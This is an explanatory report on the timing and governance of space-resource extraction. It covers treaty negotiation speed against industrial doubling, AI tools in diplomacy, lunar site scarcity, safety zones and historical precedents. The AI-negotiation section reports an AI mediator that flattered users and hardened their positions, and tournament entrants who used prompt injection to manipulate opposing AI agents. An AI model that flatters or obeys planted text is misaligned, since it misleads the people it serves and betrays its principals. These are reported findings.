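5. **Assembly and repair.** Robots putting together a new excavator or furnace, and fixing the old ones, with little or no help.
6. **Closure.** A plant of about 100 tonnes making most of its own parts.

Nobody has managed the last step on Earth either, although engineers could try it here with simulated soil and without launching anything. A successful test on Earth would be one of the clearest early signs that a self-expanding industry was coming, probably years before its first machines reached the Moon.

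## Can negotiation keep pace if AI speeds up both?

If an industry in space doubled every five years, a treaty as slow as UNCLOS could enter into force before the industry grew very large. If it doubled every year, only the fastest treaties on record would be in time, unless governments began talks well before the first factory started operating. AI could help with drafting, translation and finding compromises. But states have often lost more time deciding whether to negotiate and whether to ratify, and AI may speed up those decisions much less.

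### How much would an industry grow during the talks?

An industry that doubles every *d* years grows over *T* years by a factor of:

2^(*T*/*d*)

UNCLOS took 27 years from Pardo's speech to entry into force. In that time, an industry would grow about 134 million-fold if it doubled every year, 42-fold if it doubled every five years and 6.5-fold if it doubled every ten. The estimates of doubling time described earlier range from about one year to five, so it is very uncertain how much an industry would grow during a negotiation that long.

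These figures don't show whether the treaty would be too late, because an industry can multiply many times and still be small. It is more useful to ask how long the industry would take to grow from its first working capacity, M₀, to a scale M₁ at which positions harden and later negotiators must take them as given. That time is:

*d* × log₂(M₁/M₀)

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the first factory weighs 100 tonnes and that negotiating positions harden once the industry reaches a million tonnes. That growth takes 13.3 doublings, or between 13 and 66 years. In the table, the treaty is first proposed on the day the factory starts work. The last column gives the doubling time at which the industry would reach a million tonnes just as the treaty took effect. If the industry doubled faster than that, it would reach a million tonnes before the treaty took effect.

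| Treaty | Years to entry into force | Plant by then, doubling every year | Plant by then, doubling every 5 years | Break-even doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | 3.1 | 860 tonnes | 150 tonnes | 3 months |
| Montreal Protocol | 3.8 | 1,400 tonnes | 170 tonnes | 3 months |
| Outer Space Treaty | 5.3 | 3,900 tonnes | 210 tonnes | 5 months |
| Vienna Convention | 7.3 | 16,000 tonnes | 280 tonnes | 7 months |
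| Moon Agreement | 14.0 | 1.6 million tonnes | 700 tonnes | 13 months |
| BBNJ Agreement | 21.2 | 240 million tonnes | 1,900 tonnes | 19 months |
| UNCLOS | 27.0 | 13 billion tonnes | 4,200 tonnes | 24 months |

With yearly doubling, four of the seven treaties would have been in time. The Moon Agreement would have been about eight months late, BBNJ eight years late and UNCLOS nearly fourteen years late. With doubling every two years, only UNCLOS would have been late, by a few months.

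A treaty on space resources would probably resemble the three slowest treaties, and for those the outcome depends on whether the doubling time is one year or two.

### What would change the deadline?

Nobody knows at what scale negotiating positions would harden, and a million tonnes is only an illustration. Every tenfold change in that scale adds or removes 3.3 doublings. If 10,000 tonnes were enough, an industry that doubled every year would reach that scale in less than seven years, and the Vienna Convention would also have taken too long. If it took a billion tonnes, the industry would need 23 years, and only UNCLOS would have taken too long. At a crater with the only good ice for a long way around, the first plant might be enough to harden positions, and the growth rate would hardly matter.

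Growth would probably not be steady either. If the first five doublings took three years each and the rest took one, the industry would need about 23 years to reach a million tonnes. But after the first fifteen it would have reached only 3,200 tonnes, so governments might see little reason to hurry. If they waited until it reached 10,000 tonnes before proposing a treaty, they would have less than seven years left.

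Stopping the count at entry into force also understates how long agreement takes, because writing the detailed rules can take decades more. An industry that started with 100 tonnes on the day of Pardo's speech and doubled every four years would have passed a million tonnes in about 2020, while the ISA was still drafting its Mining Code.

On the other hand, talks can start before the industry does. With a ten-year head start, the BBNJ talks would have finished in time even if the industry doubled every year. UNCLOS would have needed a head start of about fourteen years. Head starts that long are possible, since the first self-sufficient factory may be decades away, and Pardo raised the issue of seabed mining long before anyone could do it commercially. But his example also shows that states can have a very long head start and still not finish in time.

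### Which stages could AI shorten?

To keep pace, treaty negotiations would need a smaller speedup from AI than industry gets. If AI cut the industry's doubling time from five years to one, a negotiation as long as the one for UNCLOS would have to shrink by about half to finish in time, and one as long as BBNJ's by a little over a third.

Those years would be hard to save. An AI that made every formal session of the UNCLOS conference instantaneous would have saved less than two of its 27 years. For BBNJ, preparing for and holding the conference took about eight of the 21 years. Removing all eight would leave 13, roughly a tie with an industry that doubles every year.

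**Drafting.** AI can already produce a plausible treaty text in minutes. The Russian news agency APN (2026) quotes presidential envoy Kirill Dmitriev as saying that AI helps in preparing for talks and can sketch a diplomatic agreement. He added that one can then ask it how to make the agreement better reflect Russia's position. If every delegation did this, a conference would have better drafts sooner, but the drafts would not necessarily be closer to each other.

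The American State Department uses AI to translate documents and summarise information, according to Business Standard (2026). Such tools could have helped match the six language versions of UNCLOS, although states would presumably still have wanted their own lawyers to approve each one.

Keeping up with the paperwork may be a bigger problem now. UN Today reports that attendance at the annual UN climate conference rose from 30,372 delegates in 2015 to 54,148 in 2024, while the number of official documents grew by 27 per cent. The NYU Center on International Cooperation suggests that three diplomats with well-configured AI agents could do work that used to require fifteen, though this is a forecast and has not been measured. AI also makes it easy to submit new proposals, so the extra reading might use up some of the time delegates save.

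Small delegations would probably gain the most from AI. In September 2026, on the last day of a round of UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to rework the text. They made changes faster than smaller delegations could follow, according to Xinhua (2026), citing The Washington Post. They removed several safeguards, including a requirement that people review the targets an AI system picks. An AI assistant could have told a two-person delegation what had been removed. The delegation might then have objected, which would have made the text fairer but also prolonged the meeting.

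Negotiators could use AI to simulate how others would respond to a proposal. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) builds three such simulations, in which AI agents bargain for up to 15 turns over rules for an industry. As the title implies, a simulation can produce many different outcomes without being true to life. The set-up also includes a deadline and an authority that decides whatever the parties leave unresolved. The UN's outer space committee has no such authority, so a simulated deal might depend on pressure that real delegates would not feel.

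AI could speed up ratification by drafting the national laws that a treaty requires and answering legislators' questions, which might save months in a small ministry with few lawyers. But it cannot supply the votes a treaty needs, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) still lacks them in the US Senate.

### Can AI help negotiators find a compromise?

So far, the evidence is better for AI suggesting deals than for AI getting people to accept them.

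In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) asked 164 people to play an online seller in a dispute with a buyer, played by an AI, who wanted a refund for a basketball jersey. The buyer and seller had posted bad reviews of each other, and the sellers could earn a bonus for a good settlement. Each dispute had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator.

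The AI mediator suggested a trade-off in 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators, and sellers expressed less anger, fear and sadness after it spoke. But someone still walked away from 47 per cent of the disputes with an AI mediator, compared with 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with a human one. These differences could easily be due to chance.

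Results are more encouraging when people only have to agree on a statement. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe in detail, works in several steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. One language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
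3. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system holds a simulated election to choose a winner.
4. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms.

The AI system produced statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes, and the groups were less divided afterwards. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements, a fairly modest lead. The participants also didn't have to give anything up by agreeing, whereas a delegate who accepts a royalty rate commits a whole country to it.

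In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) tried similar methods in a real conflict. From April to July 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used them to write joint statements, including demands to world leaders. At least 84 per cent of participants on each side agreed with the results, which is impressive after four months of work during a war. However, the participants already worked for peace and did not have to answer to a government or an electorate.

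AI might help most with package deals, because the number of possible packages grows exponentially too, with the number of clauses. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) tests a method for finding deals that both sides could accept, using Israeli-Palestinian agreements with eight yes-or-no clauses. Eight clauses allow 256 packages, and thirty would allow more than a billion. The draft Mining Code has over a hundred regulations. Delegates cannot compare that many combinations, but a computer can search them efficiently if it is given each side's preferences.

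Governments often hide what they want, because revealing it would weaken their bargaining position. An AI may be able to infer some of what they hide. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) had 38 students prepare for a quarrel with imaginary flatmates by talking to either an AI or a professional mediator. The AI's estimates of the students' preferences had 36 per cent less error than the professionals'.

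The AI also flattered the students. About 37 per cent of its messages contained some affirmation, roughly twice the human mediators' share. Students who used it came away attaching slightly more importance to the issues in dispute, while those who had talked to a person attached less. This seems fixable, since new instructions reduced the share of the AI's messages containing affirmation to 17 per cent. But a delegation that prepared with a flattering assistant might arrive less willing to compromise.

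Governments could go further and let AI systems bargain for them. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations over things like a chair, a lease and a job offer. Agents instructed to be warm reached agreement more often. When agents did reach a deal, warm ones got less from it and domineering ones got more. A government that cared mainly about its share might therefore choose an agent that made a treaty less likely.

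Some entrants also did well with prompt injection, planting text in a message to manipulate the other side's AI. Few foreign ministries would risk that in a binding negotiation. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised a more basic objection, quoted in Business Standard: "You can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability."

Most of these experiments used models more than a year old, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, so current systems might well do better. But better models would not remove the human work. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion changes. Diplomats must also consult their governments.

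### Could AI make promises easier to trust?

Some agreements fail because neither side can be sure the other will keep its word. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that advanced AI could help with this. Privacy-preserving monitoring could check that a country was complying without exposing everything else it was doing. "Treaty bots" run by a third party could enforce the terms. AI delegates could exchange secrets, work out a deal and then forget everything except the result, so neither side would lose by being frank.

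On the Moon, such a system might compare each operator's landings, power use and output with what the operator had declared. This could settle some of the arguments that have held up the Mining Code, such as whether monitoring data should go to the ISA directly or through the contractor.

But both governments would have to trust the system, so each would want to inspect the software and sensors and confirm that the other had not tampered with them. Negotiating those inspections could also take a long time. More importantly, verification helps when states agree on terms but fear cheating, whereas the longest arguments over the seabed and the high seas were about the terms themselves.

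### Would institutions still be slow?

MacAskill and Moorhouse also give the main argument for expecting treaties to lag behind. They write that new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and that this "wouldn't necessarily be dramatically sped up by superintelligence". People cannot think, learn or build relationships much faster than they do now, and many institutions work to fixed schedules. Terms of office usually last years, as do the careers in which officials learn their subject.

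MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technology of the past century arriving in a single decade. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within a day, they would have taken a much riskier course. States that rushed a treaty through in a few weeks might also choose worse terms, particularly if the treaty had to last for decades.

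The early years of UNCLOS fit the argument about schedules, since each step waited for the General Assembly's next autumn session. Recent talks also offer little sign that AI has made treaties quicker. GIZ, Germany's development agency, built an app called NegotiateAI to help delegations in the plastics negotiations, where countries' written positions were stored in an unstructured database. Those talks had not produced a treaty by April 2026. After the dispute over the autonomous weapons text, the 128 parties to the convention that hosts those talks agreed in November on a compromise to continue the process, as Ilie (2026) reports for the Romanian news site HotNews. Neither case is a proper test, since nobody can say how the talks would have gone without AI, but a shortage of summaries seems unlikely to have held them back.

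Still, schedules are a weaker obstacle than they look, because governments can change them. The Outer Space Treaty took less than five months of formal talks, with typewriters and human interpreters. If the main spacefaring states wanted a treaty on space resources badly enough, they could keep delegations in session all year, and AI would then help them get noticeably more done.

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, proposes that the United States pause its development of frontier AI for a month once AI progress crosses an agreed threshold. Countries that verifiably did the same could send delegates to a convention to draft treaties on several subjects, including space resources, with help from AI. A month could be enough to finish texts that officials had prepared in advance. Countries would still have to ratify the treaties afterwards, and a country that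 expected to win the AI race would have to agree to pause.

That last problem suggests another deadline, the point at which one side is clearly ahead and has much less to gain from sharing. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rivals have most reason to share while none of them knows who will come out ahead, since most governments would value a guaranteed 20 per cent of a vast resource more than a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* applies the idea to the United States and China, which could fix their shares of future resources in advance and install automated systems to monitor and enforce the deal. If one side's lead became obvious when it had only 3,200 tonnes of plant, the best chance of a deal might pass more than eight years before its industry reached a million tonnes, assuming that industry doubled every year.

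## How could the first to extract gain a lasting hold?

A country that is clearly ahead in space has less reason to share, but its lead might not last. The argument that it would last, often called first-mover lock-in, has four premises:

1. One country or company starts extracting well before the rest.
2. The early start gives it an advantage, such as a better site or a larger industry.
3. The advantage persists after rivals arrive.
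4. Later law cannot undo it.

The premise that someone will start early is easy to believe. SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying, according to a November 2026 podcast episode in Forethought's *ForeWord*. The other premises are harder to judge, because a good site, a legal precedent and a larger industry would each last for a different reason.

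### How few good sites are there?

Most of the Moon's 38 million square kilometres of surface has little to attract miners. *Concentrated Lunar Resources* (Elvis, Krolikowski and Milligan, 2021) lists the places that people would compete for. It typically finds fewer than ten key sites of each type, each a few kilometres across, although some resources are spread more widely.

| Type of site | Number and size | Main attraction |
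|---|---|---|
| Peaks with near-constant sunlight | A few km² in total | Solar power |
| Permanently dark craters ("cold traps") | Up to 50 km across; 3.5% show signs of surface ice | Water |
| Richest helium-3 deposits | About 8, each under 50 km across | Possible fusion fuel |
| Iron from asteroid impacts | About 20, each 30 to 300 km across | Metal for construction |
| Smooth areas on the far side | 6 large enough for a 200 km telescope array | Radio astronomy |

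Some of these sites overlap. Mare Moscoviense, on the far side, has room for the telescope and also contains one of the helium-3 deposits, but radio noise from mining equipment would make the telescope useless.

The sunlit peaks exist because the Moon's axis is tilted by only 1.5 degrees. At the poles the Sun circles close to the horizon all year, and a few ridges and crater rims are high enough to stay in its light almost continuously. *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (2016), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski, put the peaks' total area at about one square kilometre and warned that a single country or company could occupy them all.

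The south pole has even less of this land. Mapping at a resolution of 500 metres found no permanently sunlit area there, and the spots sunlit more than 70 per cent of the time measure only a few hundred square metres each. This scarcity matters because the final size of a lunar industry depended heavily on sunlight in the model by Metzger and colleagues.

The cold traps may hold as much as a billion tonnes of water, though this estimate is highly uncertain. Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, can hold about 35 times as much. If an industry used 100 tonnes of water in its first year and doubled its use every year, it would use up a billion tonnes in a little over 23 years. It would consume about half of that in the final year, so there would be little warning of a shortage.

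Several countries are already heading for the same small region around the Moon's south pole. *Can we avoid land-grabs on the Moon through physics and geology* (Mehta, 2026) lists China's next two landers, an Indian-Japanese rover and NASA's Artemis IV crew as all targeting areas between about 85 and 89 degrees south. The area within five degrees of the pole is about 72,000 square kilometres, or 0.2 per cent of the Moon's surface.

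Engineering could make good sites less scarce. At the Moon's south pole, solar panels raised ten metres above the ground would get sunlight more than 90 per cent of the time across a strip of 200 by 500 metres. Because the Moon has low gravity and no wind, towers a kilometre high may be feasible. They would reach sunlight from many more places, but would also cast long shadows over their neighbours. A company could also do without the sunlit polar sites by using a nuclear reactor or by mining asteroids instead. The first to arrive at the south pole could therefore gain a strong position on the Moon for some years, but holding a few sunlit ridges would not give it control of the rest of the solar system.

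### Can a safety zone keep others out?

An operator cannot own its site, but it may be able to keep rivals at a distance by invoking the duty of due regard and the rule that visitors to a lunar installation must avoid disrupting its normal work.

In their 2016 paper, Elvis and colleagues imagined a radio telescope for studying the Sun, made from a single wire at least 100 metres long. A small rover would unspool it along a sunlit ridge. Electrical equipment nearby would spoil the data, so the owner could ask everyone else to stay away without claiming the ground. They called this "quasi-property". The owner might want the telescope less for studying the Sun than for bargaining, since it could offer to move the wire in return for concessions elsewhere.

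Ordinary landings create a similar problem. NASA recommends that a new lander stay at least two kilometres from existing equipment. A circle of that radius covers about 12.6 square kilometres, several times the combined area of all the sunlit peaks. More accurate navigation would reduce the risk of landing on someone's machinery, but larger landers will blow dust and rocks further. The Apollo 12 lander blew away several tonnes of soil, and some of the finest dust escaped the Moon.

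A rival could land outside the circle and send in a rover, though a rover carries much less equipment than a lander. The first operator might respond by placing its solar panels in a ring around the deposit and joining them with cables. The operator could say it needed the panels for power, but a wheeled rover could not get through the ring without damaging it. A rover with legs might step over the cables, and Elvis and colleagues expected an "arms race" of such measures.

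The Artemis Accords call these arrangements safety zones. They encourage operators to declare the zones, within which others should notify the operator and coordinate to avoid harmful interference. The Accords describe the zones as temporary and commit signatories to respecting free access to all areas of the Moon. But they set no maximum size or approval procedure, beyond asking operators to use commonly accepted scientific and engineering principles. According to Space Daily, they also create no enforcement body.

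Supporters see a safety zone as a practical way to carry out Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty. An operator tells others where its machines are and what could damage them, so that others can plan around them. Critics, including the Chinese and Russian governments, see a safety zone as a way to claim territory without saying so. Both readings are plausible, because an operator that asks others to coordinate with it can keep them out if it can always answer that a visit would be unsafe.

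Georgia Tech's *The United States Should Act Now to Mitigate Conflict Escalation* describes a tabletop exercise that tested the idea. In the scenario, set in 2029, a fictional Indian company lands near Shackleton crater and declares a 50-kilometre safety zone. An American and a Chinese company have already announced plans to land inside it. The team playing India defended the zone as a technical necessity. The American team considered such zones useful but worried that a very broad one amounted to a territorial claim. The Chinese and Russian teams rejected the zone outright, partly because a private company had set it without any international process. Their answers were role-played, but they match the Chinese and Russian governments' real opposition to the Accords.

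If the 50 kilometres were a radius, the zone would cover almost 8,000 square kilometres, about a ninth of the region within five degrees of the pole. No landing or mining operation planned today would need that much room.

NASA plans to send three or four small hopping drones to the Moon's south pole in 2028 to photograph the ground before astronauts arrive. Mehta reports that NASA will then use the spots where the drones end up to mark a perimeter for its Moon base, intended to act as a safety zone. It is not yet settled how large such zones should be or how long they should last.

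The effect of a safety zone depends mostly on its size compared with the resource inside it. Partners in the International Space Station keep others 200 metres away. A zone of that radius would leave plenty of room in a crater 50 kilometres wide, but it would cover an entire sunlit spot at the Moon's south pole. A reasonable safety rule could therefore give the first arrival sole use of the scarcest sites.

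### Can repeated practice settle what the treaty means?

An early miner might also help establish a reading of the law that favours it. Suppose an American company sells lunar water, its government declares the sale lawful, and other countries and their companies do the same. If the other parties to the Outer Space Treaty accept this for long enough, lawyers can point to their practice as evidence of what the treaty permits. Companies that arrive later then have to work under that reading.

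Small early extractions could set precedents for much larger ones. The Japanese and American space agencies treated the asteroid samples they brought home as their own, and few governments minded. A future company might cite those samples, which together weighed less than 130 grams, to justify taking millions of tonnes. MacAskill's Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better* therefore recommends working on norms for small uses of space resources that would still be good at a much larger scale.

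After running the tabletop exercise, Georgia Tech similarly warned that an activity that contradicts a principle can redefine what counts as lawful if nobody challenges it. Who moves first also matters. Many participants thought the crisis might have gone very differently if the company had been American, Russian or Chinese rather than Indian, because the others saw India as fairly neutral.

However, practice settles the meaning of a treaty only if it shows that the parties agree, and a government can prevent that by objecting. Objecting is easy, and China and Russia have already done so. States are also split into two camps. Open Lunar Foundation's *Lunar Takes #2* counts 76 signatories to the Artemis Accords and 13 states in the International Lunar Research Station, the Moon base project led by China. Hardly any country belongs to both. Each camp could develop its own practice, which would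 not bind the other.

Lasting disagreement seems more likely than early agreement on either reading. But only five countries have landed on the Moon, so most governments could protest for years without stopping the mining.

### How long does a head start last?

A head start matters much more if industry in space builds more of itself. If two such industries start at the same size and double at the same rate, the leader stays ahead by the factor it grew before its rival started. If they double every year, a two-year lead keeps the leader four times as large, while the absolute gap grows. When the follower has 100 tonnes of plant, the leader has 400. Ten years later they have about 102,000 and 410,000 tonnes.

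If both are expanding into the same limited resource, the ratio also determines how much each holds when the resource runs out. The table assumes that both start with the same amount of plant, grow steadily until then and take nothing from each other.

| Doubling time | Leader's size after a 2-year lead | Leader's final share | Leader's size after a 5-year lead | Leader's final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
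| 1 year | 4 times the follower's | 80% | 32 times the follower's | 97% |
| 2 years | 2 times | 67% | 5.7 times | 85% |
| 5 years | 1.3 times | 57% | 2 times | 67% |

A two-year lead is therefore close to decisive if industry doubles every year, and fairly minor if it doubles every five.

The ratio shrinks if the follower grows faster. In the example with a two-year lead, a follower that doubled every ten months instead of every twelve would draw level after about ten years. It might grow that fast by copying the leader's designs, buying its machines or hiring its engineers. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century partly because they could adopt technology others had already developed. The ratio also shrinks if the leader runs out of room to grow first, for example because it has used all the good ice within reach.

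The ratio widens if larger industries grow faster than smaller ones. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) models this with the equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets the overall speed of growth. If the leader starts with four times the follower's output, the follower grows by only 14 per cent in the time the leader takes to double, and the ratio of their outputs rises from four to seven.

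Trade would weaken this effect, because countries that trade heavily grow more like a single economy. To outgrow everyone else, a country would probably need more than half of world output, and would also have to stop its technology from spreading. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country in AI could do this, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort.

In the podcast, Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, and Tom Davidson discussed four advantages of being first to industrialise space:

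- **Scarce orbital slots.** The first operator can take the most useful orbits. These resemble the sites on the Moon, and a later agreement could divide them again.
- **More chances to iterate.** Each generation of machines shows engineers what breaks. Rivals can copy much of this knowledge once they can see or buy the machines.
- **Space robotics.** Robots that already work in dust and vacuum can build and repair the next ones. A rival might have to develop its own.
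- **Mass that never has to leave Earth.** If an industry makes 10,000 tonnes of equipment on the Moon, a rival without a lunar factory must launch 10,000 tonnes to match it.

The saving in launched mass looks like the most durable of the four. A rival can steal a design far more easily than it can acquire thousands of tonnes of working machinery on the Moon. But the rival could also land a small factory and let it grow, so it would not have to launch enough machinery to match the leader's entire stock.

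### Could one company win the Sun's energy?

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Some people who study the long-term future worry that one country or company could capture most of the rest. In one scenario, which no law currently forbids, an asteroid-mining company makes solar panels from the rock it digs up, then uses their power to mine more rock and make more panels until nobody can catch up.

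In the model underlying the scenario, the leader's panels cover about 80 times their original area after four years and 150 times after five. If the leader began with $500 million, a rival would therefore need $40 billion to match it four years later. By the end of construction, after about 36 years, even a small head start could leave the leader with about five times as much energy as its rival. The leader might use that energy to destroy the rival's panels.

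The $40 billion figure depends on 80-fold growth in four years, which means doubling about every seven and a half months. That is faster than the estimates of one to five years discussed earlier. The rival would need $8 billion with yearly doubling, and less than $900 million with doubling every five years. It also doesn't have to catch up immediately. It could invest $500 million, stay four years behind, and still get a share of the energy unless the leader stopped it.

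The scenario's author admits he is unsure about much of this. He guesses that construction could begin between 2035 and 2060 and would take 20 to 60 years. When a reader asked why, he called the range a subjective opinion. He also suggests that a company could hide its purpose by posing as an ordinary mining business or by building on the far side of the Sun from Earth, but he gives this only about a 20 per cent chance of working, and not for long.

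One reader objected that any country able to build such an industry would know how much it could lose by delaying, so its rivals would start at about the same time. The author replied that a country might still get ahead by investing in space while the others concentrated on growth at home. Another reader compared today's space companies to a medieval blacksmith trying to become a modern factory. Closing that gap would take a programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to keep secret.

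The most important objection is that growth on Earth may decide the matter first. Industry here could grow many times larger, and a country that pulled far enough ahead could dominate the others before it had built much in space. The author largely accepts this. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that events on Earth will determine who controls the long-term future, and about a 30 per cent chance that competition for the Sun's energy will.

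Being first may not even secure access to sunlight, because a later rival could place its panels closer to the Sun and shade the leader's. The leader might respond by moving closer still, until the heat became too much for the materials. Whoever had the most heat-resistant panels might win.

### Could the leader shut others out?

The leader's position would be much safer if rivals could not reach space at all. Parrack and Davidson discussed whether the United States could use its lead in launch to block them. The country plans to put missile interceptors in orbit as part of its Golden Dome defence system, and such weapons might also be able to hit rockets on their way up. But rivals could jam or hack the satellites, attack them with lasers from the ground or strike American launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to develop the ability to dominate space but hold back from using it.

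A cruder method would be to block launches by filling nearby orbits with debris. Humans have already put nearly 15,000 tons of objects into orbit, according to Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), and collisions between them could make some orbits unusable. However, in an online discussion titled *could space debris block access to outer space*, a researcher who had investigated deliberate debris said he now considered it much less important than he had first thought, though other ways of blocking launches might work better.

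Either method would be an act of force against other countries. It would plainly violate their freedom to explore and use space under Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, and it could start a war. A country that only mined faster than the others would be far less likely to violate that freedom or start a war.

### What could a later regime still change?

Nobody can put back ice that a company has turned into rocket fuel, or restore scientific evidence that its excavators have destroyed. *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that researchers want a moratorium on lunar industry because they fear irreversible damage. But consuming a resource gives the company no hold over what is left. A later regime could charge for past extraction or reserve the remaining deposits for others, which would correct much of the unfairness but would not reverse the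 physical loss.

An operator's hold on a site is easier to reverse. The operator owns its machines but not the ground, so a regime could limit how long a safety zone lasts, require operators to share power and landing pads, or make them move. Moving becomes more expensive with every furnace and solar tower they build, and the operator's government would probably demand compensation. Governments have sometimes reversed early claims on Earth, so a company that reached a crater first could not count on keeping it.

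The premise that later law cannot undo the advantage is most convincing if the first to extract gains lasting superiority in power. Other states could still adopt a treaty, but they could not enforce it against a country much stronger than all of them together. Forethought describes how a country could reach this position without military action, by taking resources nobody owned and so turning a temporary lead in technology into a permanent lead in wealth.

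Suppose a country produces 90 per cent of the world's output because its technology is ahead. On Earth, other countries would eventually catch up as the leader ran out of things to invent. But if the leader had meanwhile taken 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, the others would not get those resources back by matching its technology. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of output could take much more than 60 per cent of the resources. If it could not, space mining would preserve an existing imbalance without making it worse.

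A private company would be in a weaker position than a country for some time, because its staff, bank accounts and launch sites would be on Earth, where its own government could seize them or change the company's licence. This check on the company would last only while the government was stronger than the company and willing to act against it, and other countries would have no say in either condition.

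## Has law ever caught up with early claims?

Law has sometimes taken resources away from those who reached them first, but since 1945 it has more often accepted early claims or offered the claimants a deal. The table compares four cases and gives the number of years between the first large-scale move and the new rule.

| Resource | Who moved first | What they held | What later law did | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
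| Continental shelf | United States, 1945 | A claim to seabed minerals | Accepted the claim and gave other coastal states the same right (1958) | 13 |
| Coastal fisheries | Distant-water fleets, from the early 1950s | Fishing grounds off other countries' coasts | Gave the fish to coastal states (national laws from 1976, UNCLOS in 1982) | About 25 |
| Geostationary orbit | Countries with satellites, from 1963 | Registered positions and frequencies | Kept existing satellites and reserved a position for every country (1988) | 25 |
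| Deep-sea nodules | Mining companies, from 1958 | Surveyed sites but no mines | Protected the sites of those who accepted conditions (1982) | 24 |

Only the fishing fleets lost much of what they were already using. They lost it to countries that could send patrol boats after them.

### The continental shelf

In September 1945 President Truman (1945) proclaimed that the United States had "jurisdiction and control" over the minerals of its continental shelf, the shallow seabed off its coasts. The White House estimated the area at 750,000 square miles, or about 1.9 million square kilometres. Oil wells off California were still within three miles of the shore, so the claim came before most of the offshore oil industry had developed. According to a United Nations history (1998), the claim was partly a result of pressure from American oil interests.

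Other governments had little reason to object. Truman left the water above the shelf open to everyone's ships, and any coastal country could use his argument that the shelf was an extension of the land. Several soon made their own claims. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues in *The U.S. Should Issue an Extended Continental Shelf Proclamation* that no country has ever challenged the American claims.

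By 1951 the UN's International Law Commission had drafted articles that agreed with Truman's position, as the American Branch of the International Law Association (1952) noted, but they set no definite outer limit. In 1958 a UN conference adopted the commission's definition, which extended the shelf to a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that to any depth at which the resources could be exploited. Coastal states' rights would therefore expand as drilling technology improved, and the United Nations describes a danger that such claims would eventually divide up the whole ocean floor. A rule that let space companies keep whatever they could reach would also let claims expand as technology improved.

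UNCLOS set firmer limits in 1982. Every coastal state got rights to the seabed out to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres), and about 30 states with broad shelves could claim 350 nautical miles or, in some places, more. In return, states that mine beyond 200 nautical miles must share some of the revenue with other countries, except for developing countries that are net importers of the mineral. The law thus accepted Truman's claim and, 37 years after he made it, added a charge for mining the outermost part of the shelf.

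### Fishing within 200 nautical miles

The fishing fleets had a stronger legal position than Truman, because the freedom of the high seas already allowed them to fish close to other countries' coasts. They had also invested heavily. Kravanja records in *The Soviet Fishing Industry* that the Soviet catch grew from 1.7 million tonnes in 1950 to 10.3 million in 1975, when the country had the world's largest distant-water fleet.

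Chile and Peru claimed 200-mile zones in 1947, and Ecuador did so in 1950, hoping to keep foreign fleets out. Sun (2025) describes how Western countries successfully opposed such claims at the first UN conference on the law of the sea. The second conference ended in stalemate, and the third produced a compromise that every country eventually accepted.

Courts did not bring about this change. In July 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled by ten votes to four in the *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (United Kingdom v. Iceland) (Merits)* that Iceland could not unilaterally exclude British vessels from waters between 12 and 50 miles off its coast.

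That same summer, however, delegates at the UNCLOS conference drafted rules for an exclusive economic zone, in which a coastal state controls the fish and minerals out to 200 nautical miles. The Canadian Museum of History's *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea* says the draft prompted coastal states around the world to declare their own zones. The United States and Canada did so in 1976 and the Soviet Union in 1977, according to Miles's *The Evolution of Fisheries Policy and Regional Commissions in the North Pacific*. Japan, which had much to lose, reluctantly followed. So the fleets lost their old freedom about 17 years before UNCLOS entered into force.

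American fisheries managers in the North Pacific agreed on little except two rules, which Miles gives as "conserve the stocks" and "phase out the foreigners". Between 1977 and 1984 the foreign catch fell 88 per cent off Washington, Oregon and California, but only 8 per cent in the Bering Sea and around the Aleutian Islands, probably because American boats could not yet catch that much fish themselves. The Soviet Union excluded all South Korean boats from its zone. Japan had to shrink its fleet repeatedly, and its government paid fishermen large sums in compensation.

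This redistribution was not especially fair. *Marine fisheries and the law of the sea* (1993), from the UN's food agency, FAO, found that a few coastal states had gained a great deal, while a few distant-water nations had lost heavily. The largest zones went to countries with long coastlines or scattered islands, such as the United States, France and Australia, and landlocked countries got none. Fishing also increased on the high seas beyond the new limits, where the old freedom to fish still applied.

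### Positions in geostationary orbit

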